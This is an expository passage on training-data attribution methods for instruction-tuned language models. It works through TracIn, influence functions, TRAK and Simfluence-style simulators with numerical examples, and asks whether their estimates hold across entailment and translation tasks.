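# Whether training-data influence estimates hold across language understanding and generation tasks

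## Influence estimates, instruction tuning, and what it means for an estimate to transfer

Training data attribution methods score each training example by how much it contributed to a particular model output. People use the scores to find mislabelled data, choose what to train on next, and trace wrong answers to their source. The idea is older than language models. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to statisticians who wanted to know which single outlier had skewed a regression line.

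The same language model can answer yes-or-no questions and translate text, but an influence estimate that is reliable for the first task may not be reliable for the second. *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Liu, Chai et al., 2024) observed that earlier studies had mostly looked at tasks with short answers and had left text generation largely unexplored.

### What the scores try to estimate

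A training example, z, is an input paired with the response the model should learn to give. The query, q, is the test example whose loss or output someone wants to explain. The loss L(q; θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts the query's correct response. For language models, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that response, so the loss is about 0.22 when the probability is 0.8 and zero when it is 1. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per trainable parameter, and each entry measures how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.

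The most direct way to find out what z did for q is to take z away. Train a model on the full data, train a second one on everything except z, and subtract:

leave-one-out effect of z on q = L(q; trained without z) − L(q; trained with z)

Suppose the full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and the model trained without z gives it 0.74. The losses are 0.22 and 0.30, the effect is +0.08, and z helped. A negative effect means that z did harm. (Some papers flip the sign, which is worth checking before comparing their numbers.)

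Leaving out each of n training examples in turn takes n + 1 training runs, which is impractical at large scale. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, report that a single tuning run of their 137-billion-parameter model took around 60 hours on a 128-core TPU, Google's specialised chip. They used at most 30,000 training examples from any one dataset. Leaving out 30,000 examples one at a time would take 1.8 million hours, or about 205 years, on that machine, and would cover only one of the 62 datasets. Chips have improved since 2021, but the number of runs still grows with the number of examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call one retraining per example infeasible for large language models.

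An influence estimate is the score that a method gives one training example for one query without retraining the model for each example. Some methods, such as TracIn and influence functions, compute this score from gradients. Others fit a simulator, a small model that learns from records of past training runs to predict how a query's loss will change. Still others score a training example by its similarity to the query.

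The leave-one-out effect is itself an unreliable target for influence estimates. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that even the random seed can change an example's influence considerably. Two training runs on identical data produce slightly different models, and the effect of one example among thousands may well be smaller than that difference. A poor match between an estimate and a single retraining can therefore come from noise in the retraining, so a fair test has to average over several seeds. Removing examples one at a time also hides their combined effect. If the data contain two copies of the same fact, deleting either copy changes almost nothing, but deleting both may remove the fact from what the model learns. Sindlinger and colleagues list both problems among the reasons researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect as a target. It is still the usual definition of what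 most estimates are supposed to approximate, so "accurate" below means close to it unless a test measures something else.

### Instruction tuning and LoRA

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with each task phrased as an instruction and paired with a target response. Wei and colleagues, who introduced the term, sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and wrote ten templates per dataset to turn its entries into requests a person might make. They called the resulting model FLAN. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they tuned it on all but one cluster and tested it on the one left out. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3, which had no such tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets with no worked examples in either model's prompt.

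For attribution, the mixing of tasks in instruction tuning matters more than the score. If a model is fine-tuned only on translation, only translation examples can be credited or blamed for its outputs. Instruction tuning updates the same parameters on entailment questions, film reviews and German sentences, so any of these examples might have affected the model's response to any query.

Tuning every parameter of a large model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers instead use *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). It keeps an original weight matrix W₀ (d × k) fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k). The layer then uses W₀ + BA. When d and k are both 12,288 and r is 4, LoRA trains 98,304 numbers for that matrix, while full fine-tuning would train about 151 million.

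Leave-one-out retraining is still too slow with LoRA. Hu and colleagues measured a speedup of only about 25% on GPT-3, which would still leave the 205 years well above a century. LoRA does make the gradient much smaller, since it needs entries only for A and B, so storing one gradient per training example starts to look practical. LoRA also makes some comparisons harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues tuned all the parameters of their models up to 1 billion parameters but used LoRA for the 2.8-billion-parameter one, so a difference between the largest model and the others may not be due to size.

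### Understanding tasks and generation tasks

An understanding task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether a review is positive, has a label or a few words as its answer. A generation task asks for longer free text, such as a translation or a description of some data. Here is an invented example of each, in the instruction format. RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) is a standard entailment dataset, and WMT-16 is a translation dataset from a 2016 shared task.

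| | Understanding (RTE) | Generation (WMT-16 German–English) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The bridge reopened on Monday after two years of repairs. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "The bridge had been closed"? Options: yes, no | Die Brücke ist seit Montag wieder offen. Translate to English |
| Target | yes | The bridge has been open again since Monday. |

Real data are less tidy. The English–German example that Wei and colleagues use to illustrate their format pairs a sentence about the town of Nordenham with an unrelated German target about a slope beside a road in Loyermoor. A working attribution method should flag this kind of entry.

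Older systems often treated the two kinds of task with different machinery, a classifier for the labels and a text generator for the rest. An instruction-tuned model uses one loss for both. The model reads the input x and predicts the target y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the loss adds up the surprises:

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) warns that a method that does well on question answering may miss what matters in instruction tuning, because the learning objectives differ. This standard reason for expecting estimates not to transfer doesn't apply within a single instruction-tuned model, where the objective is the same for an entailment question and a translation. If an estimate works for one and fails for the other, something else must be the cause,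 and there are at least three candidates.

The obvious difference is length. The sum above has one term for "yes" and about nine for the English sentence about the bridge. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 for the label and 6.2 for the translation, though averaging over tokens makes both 0.69. The gradient of the longer answer also combines contributions from every article and full stop with those from the words that carry the meaning, so an influence estimate built on it reflects both.

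Correct answers can also vary in wording. "The bridge reopened on Monday" would be a decent translation too. For this reason, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1,616 tasks with written instructions, stores a list of acceptable outputs for each entry. But a query's loss is normally computed against one reference text. A training example that moves the model towards the other wording raises the loss and so counts as harmful, though the translation is no worse. Labels have a milder form of this problem, since a model can say yes in many ways. FLAN's templates address it by listing the permitted answers in the prompt.

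The last difference is how far the loss can fall during training. Once a model has learned that the answer must be "yes" or "no", giving each equal probability results in a loss of 0.69, and growing confidence in the correct answer can bring the loss close to zero. The loss may be much higher before that, while the model still spreads its probability over every possible continuation. In translation, a pretrained model already predicts most of the words in a fluent sentence fairly well, and some loss always remains because even a perfect translator cannot know which of several good wordings the reference contains. The loss per token should therefore fall less in translation, although the learning rate and the length of training can easily change that in a given experiment.

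The distinction between understanding and generation tasks is still not sharp. Wei and colleagues reversed the task in some of their datasets, so that labelled film reviews were also used to make requests to write a film review. Wang and colleagues went further and evaluated every task, including classification, as open-ended text generation.

### Measuring how good an estimate is

Take four training examples and one query, and suppose that somebody has paid for the retraining and knows the true leave-one-out effects.

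| Training example | True effect | Estimate | True rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.50 | 3 | 2 |
| D | −0.01 | −0.10 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rho (ρ) compares the two columns of ranks. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are n items with no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Here B and C are each off by one, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's tau (τ) compares the order of each pair of items. The estimate orders five of the six pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Both measures range from −1 for a reversed ordering to 1 for an identical one.

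Mean squared error measures how far the estimates are from the true changes, regardless of ranking. The four gaps are 0.72, 0.15, 0.48 and −0.09, and the average of their squares is 0.19. An estimator that always returns zero has an error of 0.002, over eighty times smaller, although it gives no ranking at all. When the true changes are tiny, an estimate of zero is hard to beat on squared error. This can mislead comparisons between tasks, because a low error on translation may only mean that the translation loss hardly changed.

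The meaning of a correlation also depends on what a study ranks. Schoenegger and Roth rank the training examples for each query and average the correlations over queries, as in the table. Liu and colleagues predict each query's loss at the end of training and rank the queries. A high ρ in their study shows that the method can predict which queries will end up with high loss. If hard queries stay hard, ρ could be high even if the method captures little about the effects of individual training examples.

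### Four claims under one word

"The estimates transfer" can mean any of the following.

(a) A method that is accurate on one type of task is also accurate on the other. For example, when checked against retraining, a gradient-based estimate might reach ρ = 0.8 on entailment queries and about the same on translation queries.

(b) A training example that is influential for one task is also influential for another. For example, removing a certain German–English sentence pair raises the loss on both a translation query and an entailment query.

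(c) A learned estimator works on examples it has not seen. For instance, a simulator that has learned from records of runs over 200 training examples also predicts how training on a 201st will affect the model's performance on the query.

(d) Two methods that agree on one task also agree on another. Gradient-based and text-similarity methods rank nearly the same ten training examples highest for an entailment query, and their top tens also match closely for a translation query.

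Claim (a) does not imply claim (b). Suppose A and B in the table are entailment examples, C and D are translation examples, and the query is an entailment question. For a translation query, the true effects might be −0.02, 0.00, 0.03 and 0.07, which reverses the order. A method whose estimates are always exactly half the true effect ranks the examples perfectly for both queries, so (a) holds. But the correlation between the two sets of true effects is −1, so (b) fails. A method that found the same influential examples for both queries would be wrong about at least one of them. Claim (a) is about the estimation method, while (b) is about the model and its data, so improving the method cannot make (b) true.

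When Liu and colleagues write that their simulator generalises, they mostly mean (c). An earlier simulator, Simfluence, learns separate parameters for every training example in its records, so it cannot produce estimates for new ones. Their simulator uses the text of the example, so it can at least produce an estimate for a new one. They test it on new training examples, on new queries, and on both together. All of these tests can be run within a single task, so success on new entailment examples would not show how well the simulator works on translation.

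Claim (d) can be tested without retraining, but the test can't show that either method is accurate. If two methods both rank training examples almost as retraining does, their rankings must be similar. Strong disagreement on translation queries therefore shows that at least one method is inaccurate there, but if the methods agree, both could still be making the same mistake.

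## Estimates computed from gradients

Training on an example moves the model's parameters along that example's gradient, and the query's gradient gives how much that move changes the query's loss. Gradient-based estimates combine the two gradients, so they need a trained model, or a few saved copies of it, but no retraining. Below, g_z and g_q are the gradients of the training example's loss and the query's loss, respectively.

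### From one training step to TracIn

In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one training example at a time and moves the parameters a little way against its gradient:

θ_new = θ − η g_z

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. When the step is small, the query's loss changes by about g_q · (θ_new − θ), where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Substituting the step gives

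L(q; θ) − L(q; θ_new) ≈ η g_q · g_z

A positive dot product therefore means that the step on z lowered the query's loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds a method called TracIn on this approximation. It starts from an ideal version that measures the query's loss before and after every step that uses z and adds up the drops. In this version, the influences of all the training examples sum exactly to the total drop in the query's loss during training, a property that leave-one-out effects lack.

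The ideal version of TracIn requires knowing the query before training starts, and it handles one example per step. Hammoudeh and Lowd call that unrealistic because training on single examples would be far too slow. TracIn therefore replaces each measured drop in loss with η g_q · g_z, the learning rate times the dot product of the query's and the training example's gradients. For a batch of b examples, it divides each example's estimate by b. Garima and colleagues tested this approximation on a digit classifier with about 240,000 parameters. Over 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss per step had a Pearson correlation of 0.978, where 1 is a perfect increasing linear relationship.

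Replaying every step is still too expensive, so the practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ g_q(θᵢ) · g_z(θᵢ)

The sum runs over the checkpoints θᵢ and treats z as if training had visited it once between consecutive checkpoints. Grad-Dot, the version that needs the least compute, uses only the final model, so its score is a single dot product. Garima and colleagues warn that this score can be noisy because the gradients are tiny once the loss flattens. In their digit experiments, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed with the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also cautions that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate.

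The choice of checkpoints can also favour some kinds of data. When Garima and colleagues planted wrong labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more of the mislabelled trucks with the 150th. They think the model learned the classes at different times. The same could happen between tasks in instruction tuning. If a model learns to answer entailment questions in the first few hundred steps and improves at translation slowly, late checkpoints would provide little information about entailment.

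TracIn also measures something slightly different from leave-one-out retraining. It sums z's effects during one training run, so duplicate examples each get credit.

### The influence function and the inverse Hessian

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, aim at the leave-one-out effect itself. Suppose that the parameters θ̂ minimise the average training loss R over n examples. Give z a small extra weight ε and minimise again, which moves the parameters by some Δ. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum:

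∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε g_z ≈ 0

It was also zero at the old minimum, so for a small Δ the first term is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the move gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g_z. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. The parameters then move by H⁻¹ g_z / n, and the query's loss changes accordingly:

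leave-one-out effect of z on q ≈ (1/n) g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

A positive value means z helped. Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because it gives the effect of adding weight to z.

The inverse Hessian divides each movement by the curvature. Where the loss curves steeply, the other training examples hold the parameters in place and removing z hardly shifts them. Where the loss is flat, the same push moves them a long way. This can reverse the verdict on an example, as in this model with two parameters:

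| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gradient g_z | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Query gradient g_q | 0.4 | −0.2 | |
| Product | 0.4 | −0.1 | **+0.3** |
| Curvature (diagonal of H) | 4 | 0.5 | |
| Product divided by curvature | 0.1 | −0.2 | **−0.1** |

Grad-Dot and the influence function can both be right, even though the example z is helpful according to the first and harmful according to the second. One step on z with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the query's loss by about 0.003, mostly through parameter 1. But by the time the training loss reaches its minimum, the other examples have moved parameter 1 almost back to where it would have been without z. The remaining effect of z is mostly a shift in parameter 2, which raises the query's loss.

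Koh and Liang found such reversals in a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images with the query's label were harmful, but leaving out the inverse Hessian made all images with that label look helpful and all images with the other label look harmful. This happened partly because pixel values are never negative. Yes-or-no questions in text might have a similar problem, because any two examples with the answer "yes" raise the probability of the same word.

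For a linear digit classifier, influence function estimates closely matched the effects of actual retraining. Koh and Liang also tested a neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. Its Hessian had negative curvature in some directions, so they damped it by adding λ = 0.01 to the diagonal. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. However, they retrained from the already trained parameters rather than from scratch, which keeps the comparison close to the conditions under which the formula applies.

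Damping can change the sign of an influence score. With λ = 1 in the example above, the curvatures become 5 and 1.5 and the score becomes 0.08 − 0.067 = +0.013, so the example counts as helpful. Any λ above two thirds makes the score positive. With very heavy damping, the matrix is nearly the same in every direction, and the influence function ranks examples as Grad-Dot does. Sindlinger and colleagues note that standard fixes of this kind shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

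### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column per trainable parameter. For a single weight matrix tuned by LoRA with 98,304 trainable parameters, it has 9.7 billion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹ g_q iteratively, once per query, without forming the full matrix, and then take the dot product of the result with every training gradient. This is still slow for a large model and many queries, so later methods replace the Hessian with something easier to invert.

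Kwon and colleagues introduced DataInf in 2023 with LoRA in mind. It estimates each layer's curvature from the training gradients, with each example contributing the outer product of its gradient with itself, plus some damping. DataInf inverts each of these matrices before averaging them, whereas the exact calculation would average them first. A standard formula reduces DataInf's version to dot products between gradients, but the change of order alters the result. If two examples contribute curvatures of 1 and 9 to one parameter, the inverse of the average is 0.2, while the average of the inverses is about 0.56. The discrepancy is worst when gradients differ widely in size, which is likely when the data mixes one-word and paragraph-long answers. DataInf also ignores interactions between layers.

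EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps more of the Hessian's structure. For each linear layer, it builds one matrix from the layer's inputs and another from the gradients at its outputs, and treats their Kronecker product as the curvature. For a layer with 12,288 inputs and 12,288 outputs, the exact block of the Hessian would have 2.3 × 10¹⁶ entries, while the two factors together have about 302 million. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. A further pass over the data corrects the curvature along the main directions. Sindlinger and colleagues left out this correction because, in their experience, it had not clearly improved attribution. They still regard the factored curvature as the most faithful in theory of the three approximations they tested. *Exploring Training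 Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counts DataInf and EK-FAC among the efficient variants that still need at least one full training run.

TrackStar first compresses every gradient to a much shorter vector. As Sindlinger and colleagues describe it, TrackStar then estimates curvature, one block of the model at a time, from the correlations among the compressed gradients of both the training examples and the queries. They also scale the gradient vectors to a common length. The method needs one pass over the training gradients, but it loses the information removed by compression, the links between blocks, and the size of each gradient. Because the curvature estimate uses the queries' gradients, adding translation queries changes the estimate and can change which training examples rank highest for an entailment query.

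TRAK replaces the whole network with a linear model. Near the trained parameters, the network's output changes roughly linearly with the parameters, at rates given by its gradient, so TRAK uses these gradients as the inputs to a regression. It shortens them from d numbers to k by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products, and then applies a statistical formula that approximates the effect of leaving one example out of a regression without refitting it. The full method also averages over several trained models and shrinks small scores to zero. It estimates the change in the model's output rather than in the loss.

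### What TRAK gets right

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out how much error each of these steps adds. They compared two extreme cases, a query identical to the training example and a query statistically independent of it. If s is the length of the true parameter vector, which they expected to be large in a large model, the true influence is of the order of s²/n in the identical case and at most about s/n in the independent case. The influence of related and unrelated examples therefore differs by about a factor of s.

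Replacing the network with a linear model introduces an error as large as the influence in both cases, so the estimated values can't be accurate and the exact ranking can change. But related examples still get scores of the order of s²/n and unrelated ones of the order of s/n, so the gap between them remains. The leave-one-out formula adds very little error. The random projection causes a bigger problem because it multiplies the scores of related examples by k/d and those of unrelated examples by only √(k/d). For example, keeping one number in a hundred divides the related scores by 100 and the unrelated scores by 10, which makes the gap ten times smaller. To preserve the gap, k has to be much larger than d/s².

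A simulation with three classes and 200 parameters gave the same pattern. The ratio below is the 5th percentile of scores for related examples divided by the 95th percentile for unrelated ones. When the ratio is above 1, the two groups barely overlap.

| Score | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| Linear model | 1.49 |
| Linear model with leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| TRAK keeping 75% of dimensions | 1.42 |
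| TRAK keeping 50% | 1.11 |
| TRAK keeping 25% | 0.89 |
| TRAK keeping 10% | 0.42 |

TRAK is thus better suited to shortlisting influential training examples than to ranking the whole dataset. It could score poorly on both entailment and translation in a test that computes Spearman's rho over all training examples, even if its top ten examples were good for both tasks.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, but fine-tuning usually involves more parameters than examples, even with LoRA. Real queries also fall between the two extremes. Tong and colleagues find that a partly related example's influence is roughly proportional to its correlation with the query, so TRAK can identify it only when that correlation is strong enough. If the useful examples for a translation query each share only a phrase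 or a construction with it, they could be hard to distinguish from the rest.

### Errors that build up over a training run

TracIn is one of several methods that follow the path of training instead of assuming that it ended at a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied where these methods go wrong. To get a reference value, they left z out of a single update and replayed the rest of the run unchanged, which removes most of the noise that a new random seed would add.

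The estimate they start from, SGD-influence, takes the push that z gave at step t* and carries it through all the later steps up to the final step T:

η g_q(θ_T) · [∏ₜ (I − ηₜHₜ)] g_z(θ_t*)

Each factor in the product accounts for how one later update, with its own Hessian Hₜ, enlarges or shrinks the original change to the parameters. TracIn omits this product and uses the query's gradient at the same checkpoint as the training gradient, so the accuracy figures below do not measure TracIn directly.

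Deng and colleagues found that the largest source of error they could fix was the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The formula is for SGD, but most language models are trained with AdamW. This optimiser averages gradients over recent steps and divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the two-parameter example, suppose those typical sizes are 2 and 0.2. Ignoring the averaging, the contributions 0.4 and −0.1 become 0.2 and −0.5, and the total changes from +0.3 to −0.3. The query's loss goes up after a step that the plain dot product counts as helpful. (LESS, a method for selecting training data, adapts single-step estimates to Adam for the same reason.)

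Their corrected version, AdamW-influence, follows the actual updates. This table gives Spearman's rho between the estimates and the replayed runs:

| Training run | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
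| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca instructions | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The improvement comes from matching the influence estimate to the optimiser used in training. When Deng and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with plain SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. Each step adds an error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate until training ends. For examples used in the last few steps of the digit runs, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly, even at learning rates where it did poorly over the whole run. For GPT-2 at the higher learning rate, doubling the training text from 131,000 to 262,000 tokens cut rho from 0.672 to 0.327. Deng and colleagues also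 derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples will have large errors. On digit classifiers, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors.

The Llama rows are closest to the question of transfer because they combine instruction tuning with a generation task. The model was trained for one pass over 512 instructions, and the queries came from SAMSum, a dataset of dialogues to summarise. The reference covered 50 randomly chosen training examples. With batches of eight, the run lasted 64 steps. The learning rate was due to rise to its listed value over 100 steps, so the actual rates were presumably lower than those listed. Even so, rho was above 0.5 only at the lowest rate, where the model changes least. There is no matching test of this model on an understanding task, so the low values could be due to summarisation or to the training settings.

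One of their other experiments does use TracIn, to choose training data. Llama 3.2-1B was trained on selected parts of Tulu 3, a set of instructions, and tested on TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset. Results were measured in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. With half the data and full fine-tuning, perplexity was 2.15 for TracIn and 1.96 for AdamW-influence when both chose the data in advance. With LoRA and 80% of the data, it was 1.91 and 1.87, each with a margin of about 0.06. Allowing for the optimiser seems to help here too, but the benefit varies with the setup.

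### Why answer length matters

The size of a gradient depends on how long the answer is. The following is a derivation and not a measurement. Suppose an example's loss is the average over the T tokens of its answer. Its gradient is then the average of T token gradients, g = (1/T) Σₜ gₜ. If the token gradients all have length a and are uncorrelated, their squared lengths add up and the cross terms cancel:

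‖g‖² ≈ (1/T²) × T a² = a²/T, so ‖g‖ ≈ a/√T

A one-token label has a gradient of length a, and a 64-token translation has one of length a/8. The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The query's gradient is the same for every example in a ranking, so at the same angle to it, the label example's score is eight times the translation example's.

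If a translation example has a cosine of 0.3 with a translation query and a gradient of length a/8, its score is 0.0375a. A short, unrelated entailment example with a cosine of only 0.05 but a gradient of length a scores 0.05a, so it ranks higher. A large training mixture contains many such short examples, and some will have a small positive cosine by chance. They could fill the top of the ranking for a translation query, while rankings for entailment queries would look reasonable because short examples belong there anyway. An estimate could therefore appear to work on understanding tasks and fail on generation tasks solely because of example length.

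The factor of eight depends on the assumptions. If the average cosine between token gradients within an answer is 0.1, the ratio falls from 8 to about 3. If the loss is a sum over tokens instead of an average, the translation has the larger gradient, by the same factor of eight. Gradients also shrink as the model becomes more confident. When a model chooses between "yes" and "no" and gives the right answer probability p, the gradient at its output is proportional to 1 − p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 makes that gradient 50 times smaller, which more than cancels the advantage of a short answer. The model stays somewhat uncertain about the wording of a translation, so translation gradients should shrink less. Label examples might then dominate at early checkpoints and translation examples at late ones.

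A common remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that the score is the cosine. Schoenegger and Roth include this version among the methods they compare, and Sindlinger and colleagues use it to stop a few very large gradients from dominating. In the example above, the scores return to 0.3 and 0.05, and the translation example ranks first. Dividing by the length of the query's gradient doesn't change the ranking for that query, but it affects scores summed over many queries of different lengths.

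Cosine normalisation also discards useful information about gradient size. A training example that the model already predicts well has a tiny gradient and barely changes the parameters, but after normalisation it counts as much as one that the model predicts badly. Koh and Liang saw this problem in their digit classifier. When they removed the factor that depends on each image's training loss, many images with almost no influence received high scores. Normalised scores also don't estimate a change in loss, so they can't be added up to explain how far the query's loss fell.

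Part of the length effect may also be real. If training first averages the loss within each example, a one-word answer changes the parameters more than a long one, and the raw dot product correctly reflects that. Many training programs instead average over all the tokens in a batch, so the 64-token translation changes the parameters eight times as much as the label. An attribution program that averages within each example would then get the relative size of the two effects wrong by a factor of 64. It is worth checking how both programs average the loss before attributing a difference between tasks to the estimator.

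### Assumptions that fine-tuned models break

The influence function requires a convex loss, meaning one that is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural network losses aren't convex, and LoRA's structure rules convexity out. Doubling the matrix B and halving A leaves their product unchanged, so the loss is flat in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. These flat directions do little harm, because no example's gradient points along them. Negative curvature is worse, because dividing by it reverses the sign of a contribution. In the worked example, changing the curvature of parameter 2 from 0.5 to −0.5 would change the score from −0.1 to +0.3. Damping large enough to prevent such reversals also moves the score towards Grad-Dot.

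The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum, whereas fine-tuning often stops after one or a few passes over the data. Koh and Liang show that, close to a minimum, stopping early adds roughly the same constant to the estimated parameter change for every training example, so the ranking stays the same. This is not guaranteed further from a minimum, and influence functions have performed poorly in direct tests on fine-tuned language models. However, Zhang and colleagues found that even scores from untrained models carried some information about influence. Rankings may therefore depend less on convergence than the theory suggests, although they acknowledge that they cannot use their accuracy measure to assess attribution for one particular checkpoint.

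Both TracIn and the influence function also require parameter changes to be small. In the worked example, suppose the query's loss has the same curvature as the training loss. The dot product predicts that a step on z with a learning rate of 0.2 will lower the query's loss by 0.06, but the curvature adds 0.0825, so the loss rises. TracIn does not require convexity or convergence, but its steps must be short enough to keep this error small.

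The influence function has the same difficulty when a lot of data is removed at once. Removing one sentence pair from a large dataset may barely change the parameters, but removing all the translation data would change them a lot, and the sum of the estimates for single examples may not predict the result. Koh and Liang left open how to handle changes to whole groups of examples, which is the problem in estimating how the translation data affected a model's entailment answers.

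## Estimates learned from records of training runs

A simulator learns to predict the effect of a training step from records of real training runs, whereas gradient-based estimates use a formula. Researchers fine-tune the model on a random subset of the training data and record the batch used at each step and the query's loss after it. They repeat this with other subsets. Because each example appears in some batches and not others, with different examples each time, they can use regression to estimate how much it tends to change the loss. The resulting simulator predicts the loss curve for a run that hasn't been carried out.

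### Simfluence

Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, proposed this approach partly because gradient-based scores simply add up. If 100 training examples all teach the same essential fact, influence functions split the credit among them, and each may rank below an example that teaches something less important but unique. Their simulator predicts a query's loss after step t from its loss before the step and the batch cₜ:

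Lₜ = α(cₜ) Lₜ₋₁ + β(cₜ), where α(cₜ) = Σᵢ Aᵢ and β(cₜ) = Σᵢ Bᵢ

Both sums run over the examples in the batch. Each training example has two learned numbers: Aᵢ contributes to scaling the current loss, and Bᵢ to shifting it up or down. Suppose the loss starts at 2.0 and two batches in a row both have α = 0.9 and β = 0.05:

- Step 1: 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.05 = 1.85
- Step 2: 0.9 × 1.85 + 0.05 = 1.715

The first step lowers the loss by 0.15 and the second by only 0.135, although the two batches have the same factors. More batches like these would bring the loss down towards 0.5, where it would stay. The rule can therefore express redundancy, because an example lowers the loss less if similar ones came before it. If α is always 1, a batch changes the loss by the same amount no matter when it appears. Guu and colleagues show that TracIn and influence functions both correspond to this special case.

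The rule cannot represent the opposite interaction, in which two examples together teach a model something that neither could alone. Guu and colleagues give the example of one text that teaches a model that Paris is in France and another that teaches it that France is in Europe. Together they might teach it that Paris is in Europe. The rule also leaves out the learning rate and the state of the optimiser.

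Estimating one example's influence requires simulating a run with it and a run without it. In a batch of four with α = 0.9, each example contributes about 0.225 to α. Deleting one lowers α to 0.675 and the predicted loss after the first step from 1.85 to about 1.39, which wrongly suggests that the deletion helped a lot. The simulation therefore has to replace the deleted example with another, and the score depends on the replacement.

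Guu and colleagues fit α and β for each training example by ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Without the penalty, determining these values for n training examples requires at least 2n recorded steps and a query loss that changes during training. If the loss stays at 2.0, α = 1 with β = 0 and α = 0.9 with β = 0.2 both fit the records perfectly. This could matter for translation, where the loss may barely move. A simulator could predict that loss very accurately even though the α and β it assigns to individual examples mean little.

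The main tests used T0, a 3-billion-parameter model, on RTE and on COPA, where the model chooses the more plausible of two sentences. For each setting, Guu and colleagues carried out 32 runs, each making four passes over 64 examples from a pool of 100. They fitted the simulator on 20 runs, used two to set the penalty and tested it on the other ten. On average, each example therefore appeared about 51 times in the fitting data.

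When only a small number of parameters were tuned, the queries' predicted and actual final losses had a Spearman's rho of 0.89 on both RTE and COPA. TracIn with ten checkpoints reached 0.04 on RTE and 0.45 on COPA. Much of the improvement came from using measured losses, since even the version with α fixed at 1 reached 0.54 on RTE. Tuning all the parameters of another model, T5, gave weaker results, with a rho of 0.40 on RTE and 0.57 on COPA. None of the datasets involved longer free text, so these results don't show whether the estimates hold for generation tasks.

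### Replacing example numbers with text

Simfluence looks up Aᵢ and Bᵢ by the example's position in the pool. If the pool has 100 examples and someone adds another, there is no A₁₀₁ to look up, even if the new example is a near copy of an old one. A new query is worse still, because it needs a separate simulator with its own 2n numbers. Guu and colleagues suggested computing the factors from the examples' text instead. Chai, Liu and colleagues, in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, built a simulator of this kind, called GPTfluence, which works as follows:

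1. A pretrained text encoder turns each training example and each query into an embedding, a vector that represents its text. The encoder stays frozen throughout.
2. One learned matrix projects the training example's embedding, and another projects the query's.
3. The inner product of the two projected vectors gives Aᵢ. A second pair of matrices gives Bᵢ in the same way.
4. The simulator adds up these factors over the batch and predicts the next loss with Simfluence's rule.
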